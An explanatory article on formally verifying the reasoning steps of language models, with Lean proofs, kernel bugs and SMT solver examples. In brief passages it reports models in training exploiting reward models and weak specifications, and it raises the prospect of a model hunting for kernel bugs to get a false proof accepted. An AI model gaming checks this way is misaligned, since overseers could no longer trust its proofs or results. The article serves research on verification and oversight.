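# Formal Checks on the Intermediate Reasoning Steps of AI Systems

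## What it means to check a reasoning step

Before answering a hard question, a large language model usually writes out a series of steps, called its chain of thought. In a formal check, a program tests these steps by fixed rules. It may go through a proof one inference at a time, search for a case in which a step fails, or redo the arithmetic. Interest in these checks has grown because people read the steps to decide whether to trust an answer or to find where a solution went wrong, and some researchers propose reading them to oversee AI systems. These uses depend on whether the steps are correct, and a correct final answer is weak evidence that they are.

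*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of the field, divides step-by-step reasoning into the query, the trace of steps and the answer. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. Some evaluators split the trace at every sentence or blank line, while others have a language model split it. The choice matters because a long step can hide an inference that a finer split would expose.

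A small shopping problem shows how a reasoning step can go wrong. A buyer has 100 dollars to spend on three chairs at 20 dollars each and, if she has enough left, a lamp at 45 dollars. In a sound chain of reasoning, the chairs cost 60 dollars, which leaves 40, so she cannot buy the lamp because it costs more than 40. A faulty chain has the same steps up to the 40 dollars left, but ends with the conclusion that she can buy the lamp.

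### Right answers from wrong steps

Anyone with an answer key would catch the faulty chain, because its answer is wrong. But suppose a model had written that three chairs cost 70 dollars, leaving 30. The lamp would still be too expensive, so the answer would still be right, and checking it against the key would not reveal the error.

AI models can reach a right answer in a solution that contains an error. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. They labelled whether each final answer was right and identified the first false step, if there was one. This was the earliest step that committed to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning.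 A plausible claim without a proof did not count as false. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained an error.

Most of those errors were harmless. Eight were in an exploratory branch or were repaired by the model before the end, seven concerned side claims, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra that didn't change the conclusion, as with the 70-dollar chairs. Only two solutions had no working argument for their answer. In one, the question asked whether a violin's resonance frequency moves up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls, which is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass. In the other, the model had to count how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. It wrongly inferred that each non-zero value occurs exactly twice. The two values in question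 are distinct, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still correct.

The rate is about 16% if you count any false step, and about 1% if you count only false steps that the conclusion depends on. The lower figure is relevant to someone who wants only the answer, and the higher one to someone who reuses the steps for teaching or as training data.

Other studies report higher figures, but with different denominators. In *GRACE*, a benchmark of reasoning over supplied documents, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) report that 49.5% of the chains with at least one bad step still reached the right answer, compared with 24 of 107 (22%) for the physics solutions. They picked their test chains from cases on which language models acting as judges had disagreed, so their figure describes difficult cases and probably not ordinary output. Lee and Hockenmaier cite an older benchmark, ProcessBench,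 in which invalid chains with right answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics.

A model can reach a right answer without a valid argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) mentions flawed logic and lucky errors, and points out that the usual training method, which rewards right final answers, rewards these too. A model may also recall the answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a test in which models output only a final answer, with no steps, and the researchers looked for the true answer among the top candidates. It appeared often enough to matter, and more often on problems where the model's written steps had failed to connect to its own right answer. The researchers suspect memorization from training data, though a narrow range of possible answers also helps. The lamp question, for example, has two possible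 answers, so a random guess would be right half the time.

A check on reasoning steps has to work without relying on the final answer. Giving the checker an answer key doesn't solve the problem of finding faulty steps, and may disguise it. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models judge whether solutions contained an error. When the judges also received the correct answer, they caught many more of the errors in solutions with wrong answers (recall rose by 0.299). On the 24 solutions that contained an error but reached the right answer, recall showed no sign of improvement (it changed by −0.083, with an interval that includes zero). The researchers then gave seven of the judges each solution's own wrong answer, presented as certified, in place of the correct one. The share of faulty solutions that these judges flagged fell by 66 percentage points, although the solutions were unchanged.

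### Four questions about one step

Checking a reasoning step can mean testing whether it follows from its premises, whether those premises are true, whether it is consistent with the task's conditions, or whether the model used it. Discussions often use a single word, such as "correct" or "faithful", for several of these properties. Lee and Hockenmaier found that "faithfulness" is used to mean both agreement with the source text and an accurate picture of the model's internal process, which are very different things to test.

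**Does it follow?** A premise is a statement that a step relies on, taken from the problem, from background knowledge or from an earlier step. Premises entail a claim when the claim is true in every situation in which they are all true. The last step of the sound chain has two stated premises, that 40 dollars remain and that the lamp costs 45. It also needs one that people normally leave unstated, that a buyer who may not overspend can buy only what costs no more than she has left. Very little of what people write strictly follows without such assumptions. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests steps with a logic solver, requires the model to list them separately, even ones as basic as "a father is a parent". With the missing assumption added, the premises entail that the buyer cannot buy the lamp, and the last step of the faulty chain contradicts them.

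**Are the premises true?** If the model misreads the price of the lamp as 35 dollars, "The lamp fits" follows logically, but from a false premise. Logicians have long distinguished validity from the truth of the premises. An argument is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example of an argument that all toasters are time-travel devices because toasters are made of gold and gold things travel in time. The argument is valid, but its false premises give no reason to believe the conclusion. Lee and Hockenmaier show that the same false statement can fail either test, depending on the information that precedes it. If the query gives 1955 as the year of Einstein's death, a step that puts it in 1965 misreports a premise. If earlier steps say only that he was born in 1879 and died at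 76, the same step is a bad inference.

A set of premises can also go wrong as a set. Statements are satisfiable when they can all be true together. If a chain has somehow accumulated both "40 dollars remain" and "50 dollars remain", no situation makes every premise true, and then the premises entail anything at all, including that the lamp fits and that it does not. Hu and colleagues therefore test whether a step's premises are jointly satisfiable as well as whether the conclusion follows. (The two tests are close relatives: a claim follows exactly when the premises together with its denial are unsatisfiable, which is the form in which solvers usually take the question.)

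**Does the step keep the conditions of the task?** A model might write that the buyer takes the lamp, that 40 minus 45 is −5, and that she now owes the shop 5 dollars. The arithmetic and the prices are right, but the step breaks the condition that she may not overspend. Pham and colleagues classify this as a rule violation, in which a step ignores or breaks a constraint that the text states. It is safer to check for this separately from entailment. Some systems roughly combine the two by adding the condition to the premises of every step, but a checker works only on the premises it receives, so it can miss a condition that was left out.

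A model's reasoning steps may all be correct and still have no effect on its answer. Causal faithfulness is the degree to which the answer depends on the steps the model wrote. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing this by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. The paper treats causal faithfulness as independent of validity, since a model can rely on a step that is wrong. According to *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026), a chain can be easy to check but play no part in producing the answer, or the answer can depend heavily on a chain too vague for an outsider to check.

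The distinction between bad inferences and bad premises matters in practice. Pham and colleagues had a language model criticize the steps in four datasets and then clustered the criticisms. In the two datasets built from logic exam questions, at least 98% of the errors were failures of reasoning. In the two that required combining facts from several passages, at least 97% involved mishandled evidence, such as invented facts or facts attached to the wrong person. A program that tests only whether each step follows would suit the exam questions but miss most of the errors in the other two datasets.

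A step can also be true and valid without making progress towards the answer. For example, the buyer's chain could open with ten accurate remarks about the price of chairs that do not help answer the question. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) note that their own definition of a correct chain does not require such progress.

### Soundness, completeness and translation

A checker is sound if every step it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct step. (An argument, by contrast, is called sound when it is valid and its premises are true.) Either property is easy to achieve alone: a checker that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. Balcan and colleagues argue that accepting a bad step is usually worse than rejecting a good one, because later steps build on the bad step, whereas after a wrong rejection the system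 can prompt the model to try again. In their definition, a checker judges each step on the assumption that the steps before it are correct, and the first rejection marks the place of the error. In the chain with the 70-dollar chairs, the checker should therefore stop at the 70, even though the next step, that 30 dollars remain, follows from the steps before it.

Running a program on a few test cases is a common check, but it is not sound. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) gives the example of a program that should recognize prime numbers but is tested only on the number 3. A program that answers "yes" to 3 and "no" to everything else passes. Formal verification of programs is sound, provided that the verification tools work, because any program it accepts meets the specification. It is incomplete, however, because no general method for analysing programs in a fully general programming language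 can be both sound and complete. Both properties are possible in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) sets out a standard system of deduction in which every derivable argument is valid and every valid argument is derivable. Even there, a program may fail to settle a particular case. Hu and colleagues give an undecided step partial credit, because the solver's failure does not show that the step is wrong.

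A learned step scorer, usually called a process reward model, is a language model trained on labelled chains to output the probability that a step is correct. In some versions, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes, it outputs the probability that the chain will still end in a right answer. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that these scores can be biased or miscalibrated and that a model in training can learn to exploit them. A formal check instead applies fixed rules to a formal statement and produces something that a second, independent tool could check, such as a derivation or a counterexample. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) call a method formal only if it produces output that can be checked in this way.

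Fixed rules need exact statements, and few English sentences are exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy", which has two readings that are true in different circumstances. In a formal language, the writer has to choose between them with parentheses. Formalization is the translation of a natural-language statement into such a language, and a language model now usually does it. The lamp question becomes whether 45 ≤ 100 − 3 × 20, which a machine can check at once. But the ≤ sign depends on an interpretation of "may not overspend", namely that spending the last dollar is allowed. Using < instead would give the same result for this lamp and the opposite one for a lamp at 40 dollars. The fidelity of a formalization is how well it keeps the meaning of the original, and no check on the formal statement alone can measure it.

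Researchers disagree about how to check a reasoning step. The most demanding view is that a model should write its reasoning as a formal proof from the start, so that a small program can check every inference. *VeriCoT* (2025) takes reasoning written in ordinary language and translates each step into logic, then uses a solver to test whether the step follows from the premises gathered so far. *VeryTrace* (2026) uses a program to execute the calculations and a model to judge the deductions and assumptions. Another approach is to check a single invariant, a property that must hold at the start and after every step, such as that a buyer's spending never exceeds 100 dollars. Researchers who doubt that the written steps had much influence on the answer prefer to change a step and see whether the answer changes.

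## Proofs in which every step is checked by a small program

On the strictest view, a reasoning step counts as verified only when its author has written it in a formal language and a kernel has accepted it. The kernel is the part of a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, that checks every inference. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Lorica (2026) in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* that Lean is a big piece of software, but to believe a result proved in it "you need to trust only the kernel". The language model that wrote the proof and the tools that helped it search may be unreliable, but if they produce a bad inference, the kernel rejects the proof and only time is lost. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models because invented arguments do no harm, since "the proof checker will reject any invalid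 proof".

Yeadon and colleagues misled their model judges by labelling wrong answers as certified. Such a label cannot affect a kernel's result, because the kernel receives only a formal statement and a proof. In ordinary mathematics, an author can write "clearly" in place of an argument, but a kernel rejects a formal proof with a gap, even if the missing step is obvious.

The idea long predates language models. In 1967 the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began work on Automath, a language for writing mathematics in enough detail that a computer could check all of it. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small, independent program can check. Robin Milner took a different approach in the 1970s with his proof assistant LCF. Paulson (2026) explains in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Milner designed the programming language ML to isolate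 the kernel from the rest of the program. In ML a theorem is a protected data type, and only the rules of inference can create one. A search program can use any method, but it can obtain a theorem only by calling those rules, so the system does not need to store the proof afterwards. Isabelle descends from LCF, while Lean keeps the whole proof as an object that other programs can examine, as de Bruijn wanted.

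### From tactic to kernel

The lamp problem, with its 100-dollar budget, three 20-dollar chairs and 45-dollar lamp, makes a short Lean proof.

```
theorem no_lamp (buys : Prop)
    (rule : buys → 45 ≤ 100 - 3 * 20) : ¬ buys := by
  intro h
  have fits := rule h
  exact absurd fits (by decide)
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement. Here `buys` stands for "she buys the lamp", and `rule` is the premise that if she buys it, its price is at most what she has left after paying for the chairs. The claim to prove, which Lean calls the goal, is `¬ buys`, meaning she does not buy the lamp.

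The three remaining lines are tactics, commands that transform the goal. Lean shows the new state of the proof after each one. The tactic `intro h` assumes that she buys the lamp, names that assumption `h`, and changes the goal to `False`, which means the proof now needs a contradiction. The next line applies the rule to the assumption and adds a fact called `fits`, that 45 ≤ 100 − 3 × 20. In the last line, `decide` calculates that this inequality is false, and `absurd` combines the inequality with its denial to give the contradiction, which leaves no goals to prove.

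Meanwhile the tactics have been building a proof term, a single expression that contains the whole argument. Slightly simplified, it is:

```
fun h => absurd (rule h) (of_decide_eq_true rfl)
```

The kernel reads only this term, not the tactics. It works out what the term proves by treating each statement as a type and each proof as an object of that type. The premise `rule` is a function that turns a proof of `buys` into a proof of the inequality. Since `h` is a proof of `buys`, `rule h` proves the inequality. The kernel then redoes the arithmetic and confirms that the inequality is false. The complete term therefore turns any proof of `buys` into a contradiction, which is how Lean defines `¬ buys`. This matches the theorem's statement, so the kernel accepts the term. If the author had tried to prove that the lamp fits, `decide` would have reported an error and there would have been no term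 to check.

A tactic can be locally sound even if the proof around it fails. When Lean accepts a tactic, the tactic replaces the old goal with new ones and supplies part of the proof term, with holes where the proofs of the new goals belong. Filling those holes proves the old goal. Suppose the goal is "she buys the lamp or she keeps 40 dollars", and the first alternative cannot be proved. Lean still accepts the tactic `left`, which commits the proof to the first alternative, because a proof that she buys the lamp would prove the whole statement.

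This guarantee depends on the tactic's code until the kernel has checked the result. To check an unfinished proof, an author can fill each hole with `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning, and the kernel will check everything around it. This makes failed proofs informative, and some researchers use Lean's results on them as a training signal.

### Small formal steps in place of whole proofs

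Systems such as Safe and HERMES take the steps a model has written in ordinary language and translate them into Lean. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) instead train the model to add a formal summary of its own reasoning. They first asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to follow its written reasoning with a full Lean proof. Few of the proofs compiled, and those that did often consisted of one general-purpose tactic that had little to do with the written steps.

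Their method, PRoSFI, requires less of the model. The model reasons in prose and then lists its inferences, each with four fields: an identifier, the premises or earlier steps it depends on, a conclusion in formal notation, and the name of a logical rule. To keep steps small, each may have at most four dependencies. In one example, premise h₃ is that Hattie has moral courage, and h₄ is that everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles. Step s1 depends on h₃ and h₄ and concludes that Hattie stands up for her principles. The final step combines s1 with h₁, which says that Hattie gains community respect if she stands up for her principles, and rejects the claim that she does not gain community respect.

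A program checks separately whether each entry's conclusion follows from its listed dependencies. It can pass each problem to Lean, where simple tactics usually suffice, or to an automated solver such as Z3 or Prover9, so the model never has to write a proof. The named rule seems to play no part in the check. For example, the final step in the Hattie example cites only modus ponens ("if A then B; A; so B"), although its conclusion is a double negation. The check does ensure that each step uses only the dependencies it lists. This blocks a kind of error that Chen and colleagues saw in a model trained on answers alone, where the model inferred "selfless" from "not self-centered" with no premise connecting the two.

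During training, an output receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails, 0.1 if the answer is wrong but in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained on 769 logic puzzles from ProverQA, a synthetic dataset, and tested on its hard puzzles and an extra set that was even harder.

| Training method | Right answers, hard set | Judged sound, hard set | Right answers, extra set | Judged sound, extra set |
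|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Full Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| Structured steps (PRoSFI) | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

"Judged sound" means that the answer was right and the reasoning valid. The three methods get about the same number of right answers on the hard set, but PRoSFI more than triples the share of sound solutions compared with rewarding answers alone. It also helps on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. With eight characters, the share of sound solutions rises from 48% to 81%.

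These soundness figures come from a model judge, GPT-OSS-120B, not from Lean. Chen and colleagues needed a judge because the formal summary may leave out part of the written reasoning, so a chain can pass every formal check and still contain a bad step in its prose. They compared the judge's verdicts with their own on ten outputs from PRoSFI and found the judge slightly too strict. Five of the ten outputs did contain an invalid deduction, so the trained model was still far from reasoning reliably, though ten outputs are too few to estimate a rate.

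The puzzles were also unusually convenient because each premise came with its formal version, so the model never had to decide how to formalize the problem. The failure of full Lean proofs is weak evidence about larger models.

### Proofs too long to read

In September 2026 Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. No one can referee a proof of that length by reading it, but if Lean's kernel accepts the proof, people don't need to read it and can concentrate on the statement of the theorem.

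An outside committee applied this kind of check to OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Yang–Mills theories underlie the modern account of the strong nuclear force, but mathematicians had never shown that the quantum version is well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI gave its material to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians chaired by David Gross. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported that the committee planned to release the Lean version first and another 1,147 pages later.

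The committee began with the Lean proof. In a statement of 3 November in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking that the proof's definitions and problem statements were the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the formal version agreed with the informal one. They left the computer to check that the formal proof was valid. The hard question, Douglas and colleagues wrote on 25 November, was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first it was not quite, because the formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was a bit too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it rests on, which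 no kernel could detect.

The other large case concerns software libraries, which programmers often test by fuzzing, or running them on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether they crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for many open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 of these libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then had to prove that no input up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. The proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.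 The work found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a guarantee limited to 239 particular entry points in 123 libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a Linux system on a RISC-V processor. It does not cover applications that call a library in some other way, or the same library compiled for another kind of chip. The proofs also show only that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. They do not establish that a library is secure in general, and a library that always returned the wrong answer could still satisfy them.

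Other proofs cover the output. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. AI agents repeatedly rewrote the program to make it faster, and Lean rechecked the proof after each change, so nobody had to inspect every new version in detail. Lorica notes that such a program could still have security flaws.

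### Which theorem, and from which axioms

A kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people must judge whether that statement is the one they intended. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly safe, since nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can be proved. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 40 − 45 = 0. A theorem that a buyer's remaining money never falls below zero would therefore be true even of a buyer who spent more than they had. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, found that models in training exploited weak specifications instead of writing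 the intended programs.

Sometimes the theorem proved in Lean is not the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena Project counts about 38 results, out of 290 with Lean code, for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. For example, one paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the Lean theorem is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Even if the theorems matched, the Lean proof would not show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to its prose proof.

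Reading a theorem's statement can be a large job. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The author argues that by far the best evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. That is reasonable evidence against errors that would have made the theorem false, but much weaker evidence against errors that made it easier to prove.

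Axioms and placeholders are simpler to check, because Lean's command `#print axioms` shows whether a proof rests on the placeholder `sorry` or on an extra axiom that its author slipped in. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* tests which tricks get past which checks, using seven tiny Lean files, five of which appeared to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. All seven built successfully. The axiom list exposed two of the tricks, and rechecking the proof with a kernel exposed one that had skipped the kernel. Three relied on misleading definitions and passed every automated check, so only someone who read the definitions would have noticed them.

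Honest authors also overstate their theorems. The website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reviewed its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the website went beyond what the files proved.

### Bugs in the kernel

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid proof, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to refute the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean accepted the proof, although Kleppmann had called it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past the checker. Nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language, also accepted it.

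De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the failure to two unrelated mistakes. When Lean's kernel processed a certain kind of nested data type, it left some of the type's parameters out of an auxiliary definition and so did not check them. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False`, from which anything follows. Nanoda did check the parameters, but it failed to verify a name elsewhere, and the fake proof used an expression that exploited both bugs. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before Lean's was reported, so only an out-of-date copy accepted the proof. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

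No one would have hit this bug by accident, because Lean's ordinary front end catches the bad expression. An exploit has to send its definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting the programming features that allow this. De Moura rejects the idea because an attacker could also write the compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. He thinks the kernel has to be safe whatever input it receives. A model trying to get a proof accepted might in principle look for such a bug. As of *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, had not seen an AI agent try this without being told to.

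The episode revived the old disagreement between de Bruijn's approach and Milner's. Paulson, who notes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs as well, argues that stored proofs use a great deal of memory for little benefit. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. Two days later de Moura described something close to such a case, in which an OpenAI researcher had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for further mistakes, and nanoda caught every one the AI found. This shows that independently written kernels often fail in different places, which makes a second check worth running, but because the mistakes came from a deliberate search, they do not show that rechecking has ever saved a mathematician from a false theorem.

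Lean has since made rechecking a standard feature. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command, `lake check`, that exports a proof and runs it through a stripped-down copy of the official kernel. With the option `--paranoid`, it also uses four other kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, together with a proof that con-leche is consistent, meaning that it can never accept a proof of `False`. This rules out programming mistakes of the kind behind the Collatz exploit. Users must still trust that the set theory used in the consistency proof is itself consistent, that the official kernel checked that proof correctly, and that the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program did not introduce bugs. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to produce a second version in the programming language Rust. When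 an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead people. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, found a fault in Lean's handling of text that made check marks appear beside a nonsensical few-line proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have fixed the fault. Rerunning the check is therefore safer than trusting a screenshot, but it is not always easy. Xena Project describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran out of memory and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Con-leche can recheck Mathlib, Lean's main library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. But some AI-written proofs now exceed 50 million lines, and de Moura concedes that the current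 method of running external kernels does not scale to that size.

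## How SAT and SMT solvers test whether a step follows

Unlike a kernel, which checks a proof that someone else has written, a solver takes the premises and the claim as formulas and searches for an answer itself. A SAT solver handles formulas built from true-or-false variables and decides whether some assignment of values makes the whole formula true. An SMT solver (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") also handles statements about numbers, functions and other objects, so prices and budgets can go into a formula directly. Z3 and cvc5 are widely used SMT solvers.

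Solvers determine whether a set of statements is satisfiable. To find out whether a claim follows from some premises, a user asserts the premises and the negation of the claim. The tutorial for cvc5 demonstrates this with the syllogism about Socrates. The user asserts that all humans are mortal, that Socrates is human, and that Socrates is not mortal. The solver reports that these three statements are unsatisfiable, so the first two entail that Socrates is mortal. Logicians call this method proof by refutation.

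### Two queries for each step

If the negated claim is compatible with the premises, the claim does not follow. Either the premises contradict it or they leave it open. A second query distinguishes these cases by checking whether the claim itself is compatible with the premises.

| Premises with the claim | Premises with its negation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| satisfiable | unsatisfiable | The premises entail the claim |
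| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | The premises contradict the claim |
| satisfiable | satisfiable | The premises leave the claim undetermined |
| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | The premises are inconsistent |
| unknown for one or both | | Not fully settled |

SMT-LIB (2026), the standard input language for SMT solvers, defines the three possible answers. The answer `sat` means the solver has found a model, a situation in which every statement is true. `unsat` means it has established that no model exists, and `unknown` means the search was inconclusive. If the query with the negated claim returns `unsat` and the other returns `unknown`, the claim still follows, although the premises might be inconsistent.

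The faulty chain about the lamp ended with the conclusion that the buyer can buy it. In SMT-LIB, the two queries on that step look like this:

```
(set-logic QF_LIA)
(declare-const left Int)
(declare-const lamp Int)
(declare-const buys Bool)
(assert (! (= left (- 100 (* 3 20))) :named money))
(assert (! (= lamp 45) :named price))
(assert (! (=> buys (<= lamp left)) :named rule))
(check-sat-assuming (buys))         ; unsat
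(check-sat-assuming ((not buys)))   ; sat
```

The first line selects arithmetic on whole numbers, and the next three declare the money left, the price of the lamp, and whether she buys it. Operators come before the things they apply to, so `(<= lamp left)` means that the lamp costs no more than she has left. The three labeled assertions are the premises. The command `check-sat-assuming` tests one extra formula together with the premises and then discards it. The premises are incompatible with her buying the lamp and compatible with her not buying it, so they contradict the step that says she buys it. The sound chain concludes that she does not buy the lamp, and the same two answers mean that this step follows.

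Forming the negation is usually trivial, but SMT-LIB describes an exception. The current version of the language lets a user make a statement about every type of object at once, such as that every type has exactly one member. Putting "not" in front of it produces the statement that every type has more than one member, but the correct negation is that at least one type does. A test by refutation would then check the wrong statement.

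### How a solver searches

A SAT solver works on clauses, which are lists of statements of which at least one must be true. Suppose that x stands for "she buys the lamp" and y for "she buys a rug", and that the formula has four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Together they require her to buy at least one of the two, never one without the other, and not both. The solver starts by trying a value, say x false. Clause 1 can then be satisfied only if y is true, but that makes clause 2 fail.

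A simple search would now go back and try x true. Solvers that use conflict-driven clause learning first work out what caused the conflict. Clauses 1 and 2 both contain x and disagree only about y, so x has to be true whatever y is. The solver records this as clause 5, which consists of x alone. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and clause 4 fails. This conflict doesn't depend on any trial value, so no assignment can satisfy the formula and the answer is `unsat`. The extra clause saves no work in an example this small, but in a formula with thousands of variables, one learned clause can rule out an enormous number of assignments that would lead to the same conflict.

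An SMT solver handles arithmetic by splitting the work between a SAT solver and a theory solver. The SAT solver treats each arithmetic statement as a plain true-or-false variable. In the query that assumes she buys the lamp, M stands for the premise about the money, P for the premise about the price, and F for the statement that the lamp costs no more than she has left. The premises make M and P true, and the rule forces F to be true. The SAT solver finds no contradiction in this assignment because it has no access to the numbers, so it passes M, P and F to the theory solver.

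Janota and Jakubův (2026) explain in *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* that a theory solver must decide whether the statements it receives are satisfiable and, if they are not, return a subset that is already unsatisfiable. Here that subset is all three statements, because a lamp priced at 45 dollars cannot cost 40 or less. The SAT solver then adds the clause "not M or not P or not F", which Frade, in *SMT Solvers*, calls a theory lemma. With that clause, the solver reaches a conflict that does not depend on any trial value, so the query is unsatisfiable. In the query that assumes she does not buy the lamp, the rule no longer forces F to be true. The SAT solver can make F false, the theory solver finds no conflict, and the answer is `sat`.

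In Frade's version of this loop, which is the simplest, the theory solver receives only complete assignments. Modern solvers call it before the assignment is complete and let it force values too. Janota and Jakubův's solver handles linear arithmetic with a variant of the simplex method. It keeps a trial value for every unknown and corrects out-of-bounds values one at a time, until all are within bounds or one cannot be corrected. It calculates with exact fractions because rounding errors could lead to a wrong answer.

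### Counterexamples and cores

When the premises and the negated claim are satisfiable together, the solver can also return a counterexample, which is a model in which the premises hold and the claim does not. Suppose the lamp costs 35 dollars and the step is again that she buys it. The solver rejects this step, which most readers would accept, and returns a model in which she has 40 dollars left, the lamp costs 35, and she does not buy it. The script's rule forbids her to overspend but doesn't make her buy what she can afford. In the shopping problem, she wants the lamp if she has enough left, so the formalization left out half of a premise. After someone adds `(=> (<= lamp left) buys)`, the step follows. A counterexample can therefore reveal a gap in either the reasoning or the translation, and a person or another program has to work out which.

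An exercise in the cvc5 tutorial shows how a small model can reveal that a conclusion doesn't follow. The premises are that applying a function f to x twice gives x, and that applying it four times does too. These don't imply that f(x) = x. The model in cvc5's *Solutions to Exercises* has two objects, and f swaps them. Two or four swaps bring back the original object, but one does not. A similar example in cvc5's *SMT Theories* uses three and five applications instead, and there f(x) = x does follow. Five applications are three followed by two, so two applications must also give x. Three applications are two followed by one, so one application gives x.

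A model is a reliable counterexample only if the solver answers `sat`. SMT-LIB also lets users request a model after `unknown`, but that model does not have to satisfy the premises.

After a solver returns `unsat`, a user can request an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the asserted statements that is already unsatisfiable. In a refutation, the premises in the core are sufficient for the conclusion. For the lamp query, the core consists of `money`, `price` and `rule`. If the script had also contained the shop's opening hours, the solver could have left them out of the core. The core can help a user explain a verdict or find which earlier steps to recheck after one of them turns out to be wrong.

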